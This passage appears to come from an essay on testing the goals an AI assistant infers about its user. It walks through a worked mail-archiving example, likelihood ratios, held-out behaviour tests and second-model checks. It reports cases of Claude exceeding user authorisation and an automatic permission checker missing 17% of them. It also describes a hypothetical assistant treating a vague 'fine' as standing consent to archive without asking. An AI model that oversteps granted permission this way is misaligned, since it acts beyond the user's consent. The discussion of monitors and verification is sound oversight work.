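Many assistants ask for permission before they act, so they accumulate a long record of approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people click without reading, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

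To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

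Together with the 97% from ordinary use, these results give a rough likelihood ratio for a click. Users approve 97% of commands in general, most of which they presumably want, and testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones:

0.97 / 0.864 = 1.12

After 50 prompts, the ratio falls to 0.97 / 0.95 = 1.02, so a click by then is almost no evidence of whether the user wants the action. A refusal is much stronger evidence. Its ratio is 0.03 / 0.136 = 0.22, which would lower a 50% probability that the user wants the action to about 18%.

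The calculation mixes real users with paid testers, who weren't risking their own files and may have cared less. Anthropic also published the study to announce a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Shell commands are harder to read than "Archive 14 threads?", so Dana might be better at reviewing prompts about her mail. But the drop within a session is what we would expect if people tire of being asked, and an inbox can produce just as many prompts.

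Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A "don't ask again" click in Dana's log would support claim (3), even if she only wanted the interruptions to stop.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This figure doesn't show how many bad plans they approve, but it suggests that Dana would answer an occasional question about her goals more carefully than she would a prompt for every batch of mail.

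Even a considered approval may cover less than the assistant assumes. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had treated something the user really said as consent to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Dana's "fine" likewise answered a question about archiving, not about whether the assistant could archive without asking.

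### What people leave out

An open question avoids the excess agreement that leading questions can produce, but people's answers may leave out objectives that matter to them. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney tested how complete such answers are in "Generating Objectives" (2008). In three studies, people listed their objectives for an important decision of their own, then marked the relevant ones on a longer list. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves. The researchers found the same pattern at a technology company.

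The list itself may cause some of the difference. People who agree too easily to a spoken suggestion may also tick too many boxes, and a sensible-looking objective is hard to reject. But the list probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since people sometimes remember an important requirement only after somebody else mentions it. An assistant can therefore help its user by proposing a goal, and Molinaro and colleagues recommend that systems present inferred goals as candidates for the user to revise. They also warn researchers that even the goals people report themselves are an imperfect standard for judging an inference.

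People are also unreliable about their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict when they wanted it. The paper suggests that the effort of writing mattered more, and that citing urgency sounds more professional than admitting you'd rather not write the email. Asking Dana what she wants to happen to her mail is therefore safer than asking why she wants it.

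Choices may convey some preferences better than descriptions do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices that the same people made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a written prompt did. Participants misjudged which method was more accurate and often picked the worse one. The gap between the methods was largest among people whose decisions showed patterns like the Allais paradox, a departure from the standard theory of choice under risk, so it may be smaller for a question about mail. The result supports asking Dana for a description first and then offering a set of concrete options.

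### Predictions made in a separate room

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. To find out how well relatives know this, researchers describe a situation, such as a severe stroke, to a patient who can still answer, then ask whether the patient would want a particular treatment. They also ask the relative to predict the patient's answer. Neither hears what the other said, so the relative can't adjust the prediction and the patient can't politely go along with it.

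David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies in a 2006 review. The studies covered 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and a relative or other representative, and more than 19,000 paired answers. The representatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had talked with the patient about treatment beforehand.

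The patients were answering questions about imagined situations and might decide differently in real ones. The figure of 68% also needs a baseline. If 65% of patients refused a treatment, someone who knew nothing about them could score 65% by always predicting refusal. But the design transfers well to an AI assistant, because it separates the prediction from the answer. The result also gives Dana a reason for doubt when her assistant cites how long they have worked together, since people who had known the patient for years still got about a third of the answers wrong.

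### How to run the test

The following procedure uses the same separation. It also includes *foils*, which are invented goals that the user might plausibly have.

1. The assistant writes down the goals that it attributes to the user, and somebody stores a dated copy that it can't change.
2. Before seeing any of them, the user answers an open question about what she wants. The question shouldn't mention the inferred goal. "What would you like to happen to your mail?" is better than "What should happen to your old threads?", which already suggests that something should.
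3. A person other than the assistant writes several foils for each inferred goal and puts all the statements into the same style.
4. The user picks the statement that describes her best, knowing that most of them are inventions. Whoever is in the room with her shouldn't know which one is the assistant's. A plain form that shuffles the statements will also do.
5. She repeats the choice a couple of weeks later, with the statements in a new order and without seeing her earlier answers.

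The user answers an open question about her goals before seeing a list of possible ones, because people can't forget a suggestion on request. If she leaves some goals out, that isn't a serious problem at this stage, since the foils (the alternatives listed alongside the inferred goal) will remind her of them. Naming the inferred goal before anyone mentions it is better evidence that she has that goal than picking it from a list.

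Writing the foils takes most of the effort. If the assistant's statement is the only sensible one, the user will pick it for that reason. Users are also more likely to pick a vague or flattering statement than a precise one. The psychologist Norman Sundberg showed this in 1955, when he gave students two personality sketches, one based on their own test results and one made up of stock phrases. More than half thought the stock phrases described them better. All the statements in an item should therefore be about equally specific and equally pleasant to agree with. Good foils also include rival explanations of the user's behaviour, such as a one-off clear-up after a project.

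A user has to pick something even if nothing fits, so the form should also ask how well her choice describes her and what she would change. It needn't ask whose idea the goal was. People who planned a trip with a chatbot revised their views on that in both directions once they saw CoTrace's analysis. *Who's driving?*, by Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, reports a related inconsistency in interviews with 125 creative professionals. When they described their work step by step, they mostly used phrases that credited the AI system, such as "I use AI". When the interviewer asked who was driving the creative decisions, they shifted to phrases such as "I make the decisions". The question invites that answer, and the researchers had no logs of the sessions. But as evidence of where a goal came from, a user's general sense of being in charge can't replace the message in which the goal first appeared.

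### Dana's answers

Dana answered the open question by writing a list before she opened her profile. Her list matches claim (2) on archiving mail after 30 days, except that she limits this to newsletters and requires the assistant to show her the threads first.

Three claims are too few for a score, so a friend collects every goal that the assistant attributes to Dana in its profile, plans and summaries. He finds 12, including claims (1) and (2), and writes four foils for each. Because she has already read some of the profile, he rewords the assistant's statements so that she can't recognise them by their phrasing. For claim (2), the form shows her these five:

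- Mail older than 30 days goes into the archive.
- Newsletters older than 30 days go into the archive after she has looked through the list.
- Old mail stays in the inbox, with a flag if she hasn't replied.
- All the mail about a project goes into the archive when the project ends.
- Each message goes into the archive as soon as she has answered it.

She picks the assistant's version in 6 of the 12 items. (Her answers and all the percentages below are illustrative.) If she picked at random, she would choose it 12 × 1/5 = 2.4 times on average, and the probability of choosing it six times or more would be

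Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.2*ᵏ* × 0.8¹²⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.02, summed from *k* = 6 to 12

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of 12. So a score of six would be unusual for someone who picked at random.

Dana's result doesn't show that the assistant has learned much about her in particular, because its versions may simply be popular. Her friend can check this by having some colleagues take the same test about themselves. If they pick the assistant's versions 40% of the time, a person the assistant knows nothing about would score 4.8 on average and would have a probability of about 0.33 of scoring six or more, so Dana's result would be quite ordinary. Without the colleagues' answers as a baseline, a high score may only mean that the assistant has described what most people want.

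Nor does a good total vouch for any single goal. For claim (2), Dana picks the newsletters and not the assistant's version. Suppose that people who hold a goal exactly as stated fail to pick it 30% of the time, because they read carelessly or a foil appeals to them that day. People who don't hold it fail to pick it 80% of the time, as they would by choosing at random among five statements. Her failure to pick it then has a likelihood ratio of

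0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

and lowers even odds on claim (2) to 27%. If she had picked it, the ratio would have been 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which raises even odds to 78%.

The leading question would have given the opposite impression. Suppose that 95% of people who want their old threads archived would say yes to "You want me to archive threads older than 30 days, right?", and so would 80% of people who don't. Dana says yes. The ratio is

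0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19

and even odds rise to 54%. An assistant that recorded this as "Dana confirmed that she wants old threads archived" would have turned very weak evidence into something that reads like proof. A "no" would have been worth more, with a ratio of 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, but few people give one.

The statement Dana picked overlaps with claim (2). Both involve archiving mail after 30 days, so her choice is evidence against the claim as written, but not against all archiving. She may well be pleased if the assistant archives old newsletters, but following the profile entry, it would also archive a complaint she hasn't answered.

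Two weeks later she takes the test again and picks the same statement. Her friend shouldn't multiply the odds by 0.375 a second time, because she may remember her first answer, and whatever led her to the newsletters once could do so again. Repeating the test mainly guards against the chance that her first answer came from a passing mood. If she had switched to the assistant's version, he would have had to treat her first choice as much weaker evidence. Her consistency also limits how well any assistant can score. If she agreed with her own earlier answers on only nine of 12 items, blaming the assistant for missing a few would make little sense.

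The friend left claim (3) out of the test because Dana could choose a statement about what she likes without ever having given the permission. Instead, he asks her, "When may the assistant move mail without checking with you?" She answers, "Never, until I've seen the list." The profile should quote this answer with its date, because it settles what the assistant may do from now on, though it doesn't show what she authorised in March.

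## Predicting behaviour that the assistant neither saw nor influenced

When Dana chose between five statements, she preferred a rule about newsletters to the assistant's claim (2), that she wants threads older than 30 days archived. But people can be wrong about what they want, so her friend also compares the claim with what she has done. Her recent log is little use for this because the assistant read it when inferring the goal, so the goal was bound to fit it. The assistant has also been archiving threads since March, which changes what Dana sees and does. Her friend needs *held-out behaviour*, meaning actions of hers that the assistant didn't see when it inferred the goal and, ideally, couldn't have influenced.

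### How to run the test

1. Write down what the goal predicts, as a probability for each action, and store a dated copy.
2. Write down a baseline prediction for the same actions, for example from what other people do.
3. Collect the held-out behaviour.
4. Score both predictions and compare them.

The first step takes some judgement, because "wants old threads archived" doesn't imply any particular number. Somebody has to decide that a person with this goal would archive, say, 80% of her old threads. The assistant may supply the number, as long as it can't see the outcome, because anyone who picks the number after looking at the behaviour can make almost any goal fit.

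Held-out behaviour can come from before the assistant's first suggestion, which in Dana's case was on 3 March. The assistant can't have affected this behaviour, but it may be out of date. Newer behaviour can come from weeks in which the assistant doesn't make suggestions, archive anything, mention archiving or read the log. A coin toss should decide which weeks to use. If Dana instead switched the assistant off whenever she was busy, she might archive little only because she had no time.

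The coin toss also allows an estimate of the assistant's influence. Suppose Dana archives 80% of her old threads by hand in weeks with suggestions and 55% in weeks without them. Apart from chance, the suggestions account for the difference of 25 percentage points. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a system with one that does nothing. The coin toss only approximates that comparison, because Dana may still remember earlier suggestions in weeks without them.

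### The log score

The *log score* rates a prediction by the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. For *n* actions, the average loss is

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the prediction gave to what the user did on occasion *i*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A lower loss is better. A prediction that was certain and right loses nothing, whereas one that ruled out something that then happened has an infinite loss. Exaggerating doesn't help, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect the lowest loss by saying 60%.

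The losses also give the likelihood ratio between the goal's prediction and the baseline:

likelihood ratio = exp(*n* × (baseline's loss − goal's loss))

Dana's old mail program, which the assistant has never had access to, made her click "archive" or "keep" for every thread her archiving filter picked out, and logged her choices. The last batch before she changed programs contained 20 threads. Before opening the log, her friend decides that claim (2) predicts she archived 80% of them. Colleagues who used the same filter archived about half of the threads it picked out, so the baseline is 50%. He finds that she archived 12 and kept eight. (All these figures are illustrative.)

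| Prediction | Loss for each archived thread | Loss for each kept thread | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim (2): she archives 80% | 0.2231 | 1.6094 | 0.778 |
| Baseline: she archives 50% | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0.693 |

The likelihood ratio is exp(20 × (0.693 − 0.778)), or about 0.18, which lowers the probability of claim (2) from 50% to about 16%, even though Dana archived most of the threads. Counting correct guesses would have favoured the claim, because guessing "archive" every time is right 60% of the time and tossing a coin only 50%. But Dana archived 12 threads, which is closer to the 10 expected under the baseline than to the 16 expected under the claim. Dana would have had to archive at least 14 for the result to favour the claim.

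Her friend shouldn't rely too heavily on the 0.18, because the calculation treats the threads as 20 separate decisions. If she dealt with them in five groups of four and treated every thread in a group alike, she made only five decisions, three to archive and two to keep. The ratio is then 0.66, which is hardly evidence.

The result also depends on the baseline. If colleagues had archived only 30% of such threads, the same 12 out of 20 would have favoured the claim by almost 6 to 1, so he has to settle the baseline before he opens the log. Even if he had chosen his prediction after seeing the log, the best-fitting rate, 60%, would beat the 50% baseline by only 1.5 to 1. These 20 threads therefore can't much support any version of the claim that gives a single rate for all old mail.

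### Using someone else's profile as a control

*Digital twins* are models that answer survey questions as a particular person would, and how accurate they seem depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each. Twins built from these answers predicted new answers with about 72% accuracy. People's own earlier answers predicted their later ones with about 82% accuracy, so the twins reached 88% of that baseline, and even a perfect twin could hardly have got much beyond it.

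A model's accuracy in predicting a person's behaviour should be compared with how well it does without knowing the person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a full description of the person had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that knew only demographic facts, such as age and sex, and 0.629 for random answers. A full description was only modestly better than no information about the person, so most of the gain over random answers apparently came from what the model already knew about people in general. Other studies find a larger benefit from personal detail. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites one in which twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a social survey 83% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers, compared with 74% for twins with demographic facts only.

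Dana's friend can run a similar control by predicting her behaviour from another user's profile. Suppose the same assistant has a profile of one of her colleagues, which implies that the colleague archives 70% of old threads. This prediction has a loss of 0.696 on Dana's 20 threads, which is better than the 0.778 from her own profile. One colleague could match her by luck, so the friend should try several profiles. But if other users' profiles regularly predict Dana's behaviour as well as her own does, the assistant has learned what email users generally do rather than what is particular to Dana.

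Researchers have tried this control on personalised language models, though apparently not on the goals an assistant infers. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examined it most closely. The researchers had a model assign news articles to one of 15 categories using the user's earlier articles, then replaced those articles with other histories.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
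|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A mixture of other users' articles, in the same categories as the user's own | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None (a separate model trained without histories) | 77.1% |

Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. This drop does not by itself show that the model had accurate information about individual users, because a random user also writes about other topics. When the replacement history covered the same categories, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy was also 7.9 points lower with the random history than with no history, so most of the 10.1-point drop came from the harm done by a misleading history.

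The remaining advantage may not carry over to new users. For people whose data the model was trained on, predictions from their own history scored 3.2 points higher than predictions from a similar user's. For people not in the training data, the advantage was 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Dana's friend should therefore borrow profiles from colleagues who get mail similar to hers, and also include a prediction that uses no profile.

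*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the control to single records. It first measures how much a profile, compared with no profile, raises the average log probability (the log score with its sign reversed) of what the user wrote or chose. It then replaces one record at a time with a record from another user in a similar situation, matching on topic, length and other things known before the user acted.

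For Dana, this would mean replacing her decision to keep an old invoice with a colleague's decision about a similar invoice. If the prediction is equally accurate, her record was useful only as an example of how people treat invoices. Liu and colleagues use the method to choose which records a model should read, but it could also show which parts of a profile are specific to its owner.

### How well current systems infer and predict

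Few studies test whether the goals an assistant infers predict what its user does later, and most of those that do test only part of this.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches a person's computer use and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, for example, it might infer with full confidence that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit. In one study, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence. In a second study, five people let a version of the system watch their screens for five days, and the share rated accurate was 79%.

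The researchers also measured *calibration*, which is good if, for example, about 70% of the statements made with 70% confidence are correct. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 on email and 0.28 on screens. The researchers describe it as well calibrated and say that most of the error came from too little confidence.

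These scores look less impressive beside simple baselines. Giving every statement a confidence of 50% always results in a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than the system's score on screens. On email, giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, and the system's own confidence scores did little better. Shaikh and colleagues are right, though, that an underconfident assistant is less of a nuisance than an overconfident one.

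The accuracy figures come from people judging statements about themselves, which are easy to agree with, as Forer's students showed. Two cut-down versions of the system were about as accurate as the full one (73% and 74%), and Shaikh and colleagues point out that accurate statements can be trivial. In the screen study, the system observed people for 24 hours before showing them any suggestions. Behaviour from a longer period like this would make good held-out data if the researchers kept it out of the system's memory.

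A successor, *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), does test predictions against what people did next. It uses phone screenshots that 20 people contributed over four weeks in 2021, years before the system existed, so the system can't have influenced what they did. The researchers trained a model called LongNAP on each person's first two weeks, validated it on the third and tested it on the fourth. The model had to predict the next eight actions from the last 16. A second model rated how similar the predicted and actual actions were, from 0 to 1.

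LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best baseline, Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which the main actions roughly match, and this rose to 26% where the model was most confident. LongNAP did unusually well (0.46) on one participant who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, but so did the baseline (0.42), because a strict routine is easy to predict.

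The study also includes a comparison similar to the control that uses other people's profiles. One LongNAP trained on ten people and tested on five others scored about 0.26 on average, compared with 0.38 for models trained on each of those five individually. This suggests that LongNAP learns something specific to each person, but the tests seem to have covered different stretches of data, and the shared model could still look up the new person's earlier actions. LongNAP also predicts actions, not goals. It gives reasons for its predictions, such as that the user tends to put off writing, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether those reasons are accurate.

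Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested goal inference directly. They made 3,477 recordings of 348 people who wore camera glasses and acted out short scripts, each with a goal fixed in advance. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and then faces another item, and the goal is to look up whether that item can go in too. Models received the video, a transcript of the sound, summaries of earlier recordings of the same person, and invented calendars, messages and similar data.

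| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the goal from four dissimilar options | 97% | 91% |
| Pick the goal from four similar options | 93% | 84% |
| Write the goal without any options | not tested | 0.55 out of 1 |

The people answered 584 questions, all about recordings in which sound and vision were enough to identify the goal, because they struggled to read through the other data. In the open-ended task, a language model gave 1 point for a very relevant goal, half a point for a borderline one and nothing for an irrelevant one. The figure in the paper's summary, that models produce relevant goals "only 55% of the time", is therefore an average score. Models did much better when they picked the goal from a list than when they wrote it themselves.

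These scores ignore the models' confidence, so they don't measure calibration. Larger models did better, and models newer than those tested, such as GPT-4.1, would probably do better still. But the participants were acting out goals from a script, so their behaviour matched their goals more closely than it would in everyday life. A model that recognises the recycling script may still be unable to tell whether Dana wants her old mail.

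### Choosing the situations to test

Dana's log contained whichever threads her filter picked out, but a tester who can choose the situations needs fewer of them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) work out how few questions are needed to check that a robot's values agree with a person's, and compare the resulting test to a driving test.

They assume that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features:

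value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* measures a feature of the outcome, and each *w* is the weight that the person or robot gives it. If someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, their weights must satisfy

*w*₁(*x*₁ᴬ − *x*₁ᴮ) + *w*₂(*x*₂ᴬ − *x*₂ᴮ) + … > 0

With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. The inequality allows only the points on one side of a line through the origin. Each further preference adds another line, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge. Any robot whose weights lie inside the wedge makes only choices that the person would also consider best. Many of the inequalities usually follow from a few others, so the test needs only those few.

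Suppose Dana's assistant considers how many threads archiving a batch of mail would clear and how many unanswered messages it would hide when deciding whether to archive it. To Dana, each cleared thread is worth 1, each hidden unanswered message is worth −5, and leaving the batch alone is worth 0. Suppose also that there are only four kinds of batch.

| Batch | Threads cleared | Unanswered messages hidden | Value to Dana of archiving | Her choice |
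|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 25 | Archive |
| B | 20 | 2 | 10 | Archive |
| C | 10 | 4 | −10 | Leave |
| D | 5 | 5 | −20 | Leave |

Her choice for batch B means 20*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ > 0, which rules out half of all possible pairs of weights. Her choice for batch C means 10*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ < 0. Both can hold only if clearing threads counts in favour of archiving and hiding a message counts between 2.5 and 10 times as much against it. Together, the two choices rule out about 96% of the possible pairs. Anyone whose weights fall within those limits would archive A and leave D, so two questions are enough to check the assistant on all four kinds of batch.

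An assistant with weights of 1 and −1 would archive batch C (10 − 4 = 6) and fail. One with weights of 1 and −4 would pass and agree with Dana on all four batches, although its weights differ slightly from hers. But the guarantee covers only these four. Dana would leave a new kind of batch with 14 threads and three unanswered messages (14 − 15 = −1), while this assistant would archive it (14 − 12 = 2).

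Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to check the robot, to within a chosen tolerance, in all environments with the same states and rewards, including new ones. This holds if the tester can design the two environments and see everything the robot would do in them.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The robot always chooses what is best according to its own weights.
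- The robot and the person describe outcomes with the same features.
- The tester knows the person's values, or at least enough of their preferences.
- The tester can ask for the robot's weights, values or preferences, and get truthful answers.

A tester who can only watch single actions cannot get an exact guarantee, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. Brown and colleagues also tried an approximate version in a driving simulator. With preferences from a simulated person, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The paper leaves open many questions about this case, in which neither side can write down its values.

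The method tests a robot against a person, so it treats Dana's choices as correct and can't reveal mistakes in them. It also can't detect a missing feature. If neither weight concerns whether Dana has looked through the list first, an assistant could pass and still annoy her with every batch it archives.

Still, the geometry helps Dana's friend choose cases. Claim (2) and the rule Dana picked on the form both predict that she archives old newsletters, so those newsletters can't help him decide between the two. He should look at what she does with old mail that isn't a newsletter.

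### When behaviour reflects habit

One objection is that behaviour shows what people are used to doing or can't resist, not what they want. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate next-action prediction with a user who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good predictor will predict more snoozing, probably correctly, but the user presumably set the alarm to get up. The researchers acknowledge this problem, noting that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

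Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence for a goal if habit would have predicted the same thing. One remedy is for Dana's friend to use a tougher baseline, predicting that Dana will keep doing what she did last month rather than what most people do. Predictions based on a goal can beat this baseline only when circumstances change, for instance when her mailbox is nearly full or archiving suddenly takes no effort.

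Dana's old program provided such a change. It showed her each thread and made "archive" and "keep" equally easy to choose. Procrastination can explain why she now leaves threads alone in most weeks, but it doesn't explain well why she clicked "keep" eight times. Habit could still play a part, for example if she clicked "keep" without thinking whenever she recognised the sender.

Her friend tested claim (2) together with several assumptions, and any of them may explain the failed prediction. Perhaps 80% was too high for somebody who wants old mail archived but makes many exceptions. Perhaps she wants it archived now but didn't then. Molinaro and colleagues point out that people take up, revise and abandon goals, and don't always pursue them rationally. The ratio of 0.18 therefore counts against the claim as he spelled it out, and against other versions only as far as they make similar predictions.

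However, excuses of this kind weaken the claim's predictions. If the claim's defenders say that Dana wants old threads archived but is so inconsistent that she archives only half of them, the claim now predicts the same behaviour as the baseline. Its likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever she does, so her behaviour can no longer support it or count against it. They would need other evidence, such as messages she wrote before she had the assistant.

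A better response is to propose a more specific goal and test it on new behaviour. The old log doesn't record who sent each thread, so Dana's friend can't use it to test the newsletter rule. Instead, he could wait for some weeks when the assistant is off and show Dana 20 more old threads, 12 of them newsletters. Beforehand, he would write down the rule's prediction that she will archive 90% of the newsletters and 10% of the other threads.

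Suppose Dana archives 11 of the 12 newsletters and one of the eight other threads. The rule's average loss is 0.325, and the likelihood ratio favours it by about 1,570 over a baseline of 50% for every thread. But most people are happy to archive old newsletters. If her colleagues archive 75% of them and 12.5% of other old mail, a baseline that uses those rates still averages 50% across the 20 threads, but its loss is 0.378 and the ratio falls to 2.9. As with the news articles that Romanova and colleagues used, the type of material explains most of the apparent success. Dana probably has the goal, but so do many other people, and the assistant could have guessed it without knowing her.

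Neither batch of threads tests claim (3), that the assistant may archive without asking. In both cases Dana saw every thread before it moved.

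## Checking with a second model or with the assistant's internal states

Questioning Dana takes up her time, and testing a goal on new behaviour can take weeks. Her friend can also give her record to a second language model and compare the goals it attributes to her with those the assistant attributes to her. This takes only a few minutes, but it is a less independent check than the others.

Like the assistant, the second model has access only to the record, not to Dana's mind, so its answer adds nothing for someone who has read the whole record and interpreted it well. It can help someone who hasn't, because the second model may find a message the assistant overlooked or propose a goal missing from the assistant's list. The second model's answer is more useful if the friend also supplies material the assistant never had, such as the log of Dana's old mail program.

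### Inferring a goal from what the assistant did

A method called InferAct uses a second model to check an agent just before a costly step, such as clicking "Buy Now". Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, describe how it works:

1. The second model reads the agent's actions, together with what the agent saw after each one, and writes down the task the agent seems to be carrying out.
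2. It judges whether completing that task would also complete the user's task.
3. If the answer is no, it judges whether the agent is at least on the way to completing the user's task. If not, the software alerts the user.

In one example, a user wants white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, and the agent is about to buy shades that can be cut to size. When the researchers simply asked a model whether the agent had acted correctly, it answered yes. InferAct described the agent's task as finding a white blackout shade that can be custom cut. Completing that task doesn't guarantee the right size, so InferAct raised an alarm.

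Fang and colleagues tested the method on online shopping, questions that require a web search, and chores in a simulated home. They used the *macro-F1* score, which averages how well a checker identifies wrong actions and how well it identifies right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the results were:

| Test | Asking directly whether the agent is right | InferAct |
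|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.289 | 0.590 |
| Search questions | 0.538 | 0.599 |
| Household chores | 0.550 | 0.815 |

InferAct also did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of test and model. In the shopping test, asking directly missed 86% to 92% of the wrong purchases, depending on the price, while InferAct missed at most 13%.

InferAct's low miss rate on the shopping tasks is less impressive when compared with a checker that raises an alarm at every purchase. The agent completed only 30% of the tasks correctly, so that checker would miss no errors, and about 30% of its alarms would be false. InferAct's reliability score implies that about 28% of its alarms were false, which is hardly better. InferAct was better at telling errors from correct actions in the simulated home. The agent got 65% of the chores right, so constant alarms would have been false about 65% of the time. About 36% of InferAct's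 alarms were false, and it missed 5–10% of the errors.

The researchers also measured how much reviewing work InferAct saves. A simulated reviewer who knew the right answers gave the shopping agent feedback over three rounds. The agent's success rate rose from 30% to 47.7% when InferAct chose which tasks to review, up to half of them, and to 57% when the reviewer checked every task. A trial with human reviewers had only three participants.

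Fang and colleagues assume that the user's instruction is clear and treat it as the right answer. InferAct therefore tests whether an agent is following an instruction, not whether anyone has correctly inferred an unstated goal. But Dana's friend can adapt it by showing the second model everything the assistant has done to Dana's mail since March and asking what the assistant is trying to achieve. Suppose the model answers, "Move everything older than 30 days out of the inbox, without review." In the list she wrote before opening her profile, Dana limited archiving to newsletters and asked to see the threads first. Completing the task the model inferred wouldn't complete the one Dana described, so the assistant is pursuing a different goal.

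He can also show the second model only Dana's own messages and clicks and ask what she wants done with her old mail. If it answers that she wants old mail out of the way, that supports the requirement to archive but not the 30-day limit. He should therefore compare the two goals one requirement at a time, not just check whether they sound similar.

### What the second model should not read

The second model shouldn't see the assistant's summaries, plans, profile entries or explanations. Suppose that a model which reads only Dana's side of the record agrees with 90% of true claims about her and 30% of false ones. (These percentages and those below are illustrative.) Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of

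0.90 / 0.30 = 3

and raises even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Now suppose it also reads the summary line "Dana approved automatic archiving", and this leads it to agree with 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The ratio falls to 1.06 and even odds rise only to 51%, because the second model is now mostly repeating the line.

Anthropic's permission checker for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the assistant's actions, but not the assistant's explanations or the output of its tools. It did worse in tests when it read those too. Without them, it still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

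Dana's friend shouldn't leave out everything the assistant wrote, because Dana's "fine" is unclear without the question it answers. The friend should keep that question and clearly label it as the assistant's, because models sometimes confuse who said what.

### When two models make the same mistake

Even if the second model never sees the assistant's explanations, it may make the same assumptions, because developers train their models on similar text. If both models assume that people with crowded inboxes want them cleared, the second will tend to accept claim (2), that Dana wants threads older than 30 days archived, whether or not it is true. Suppose this raises the share of false claims it accepts from 30% to 75%. The ratio is then

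0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2

and even odds become 55% rather than 75%.

| Share of false claims the second model accepts | Ratio if it agrees | Probability if it agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |

Disagreement is still fairly strong evidence in the second row. If two models share their assumptions but disagree about Dana, her friend has good reason to look at the messages behind the disagreement.

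Asking more models may not help either. Three models with a ratio of 3 each would together give odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, if their errors were independent. But if all three accept the same false claims for the same reason, their combined ratio stays at 1.2.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others,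 rather than because the models are alike, but a tempting misreading of Dana's record would also mislead both models.

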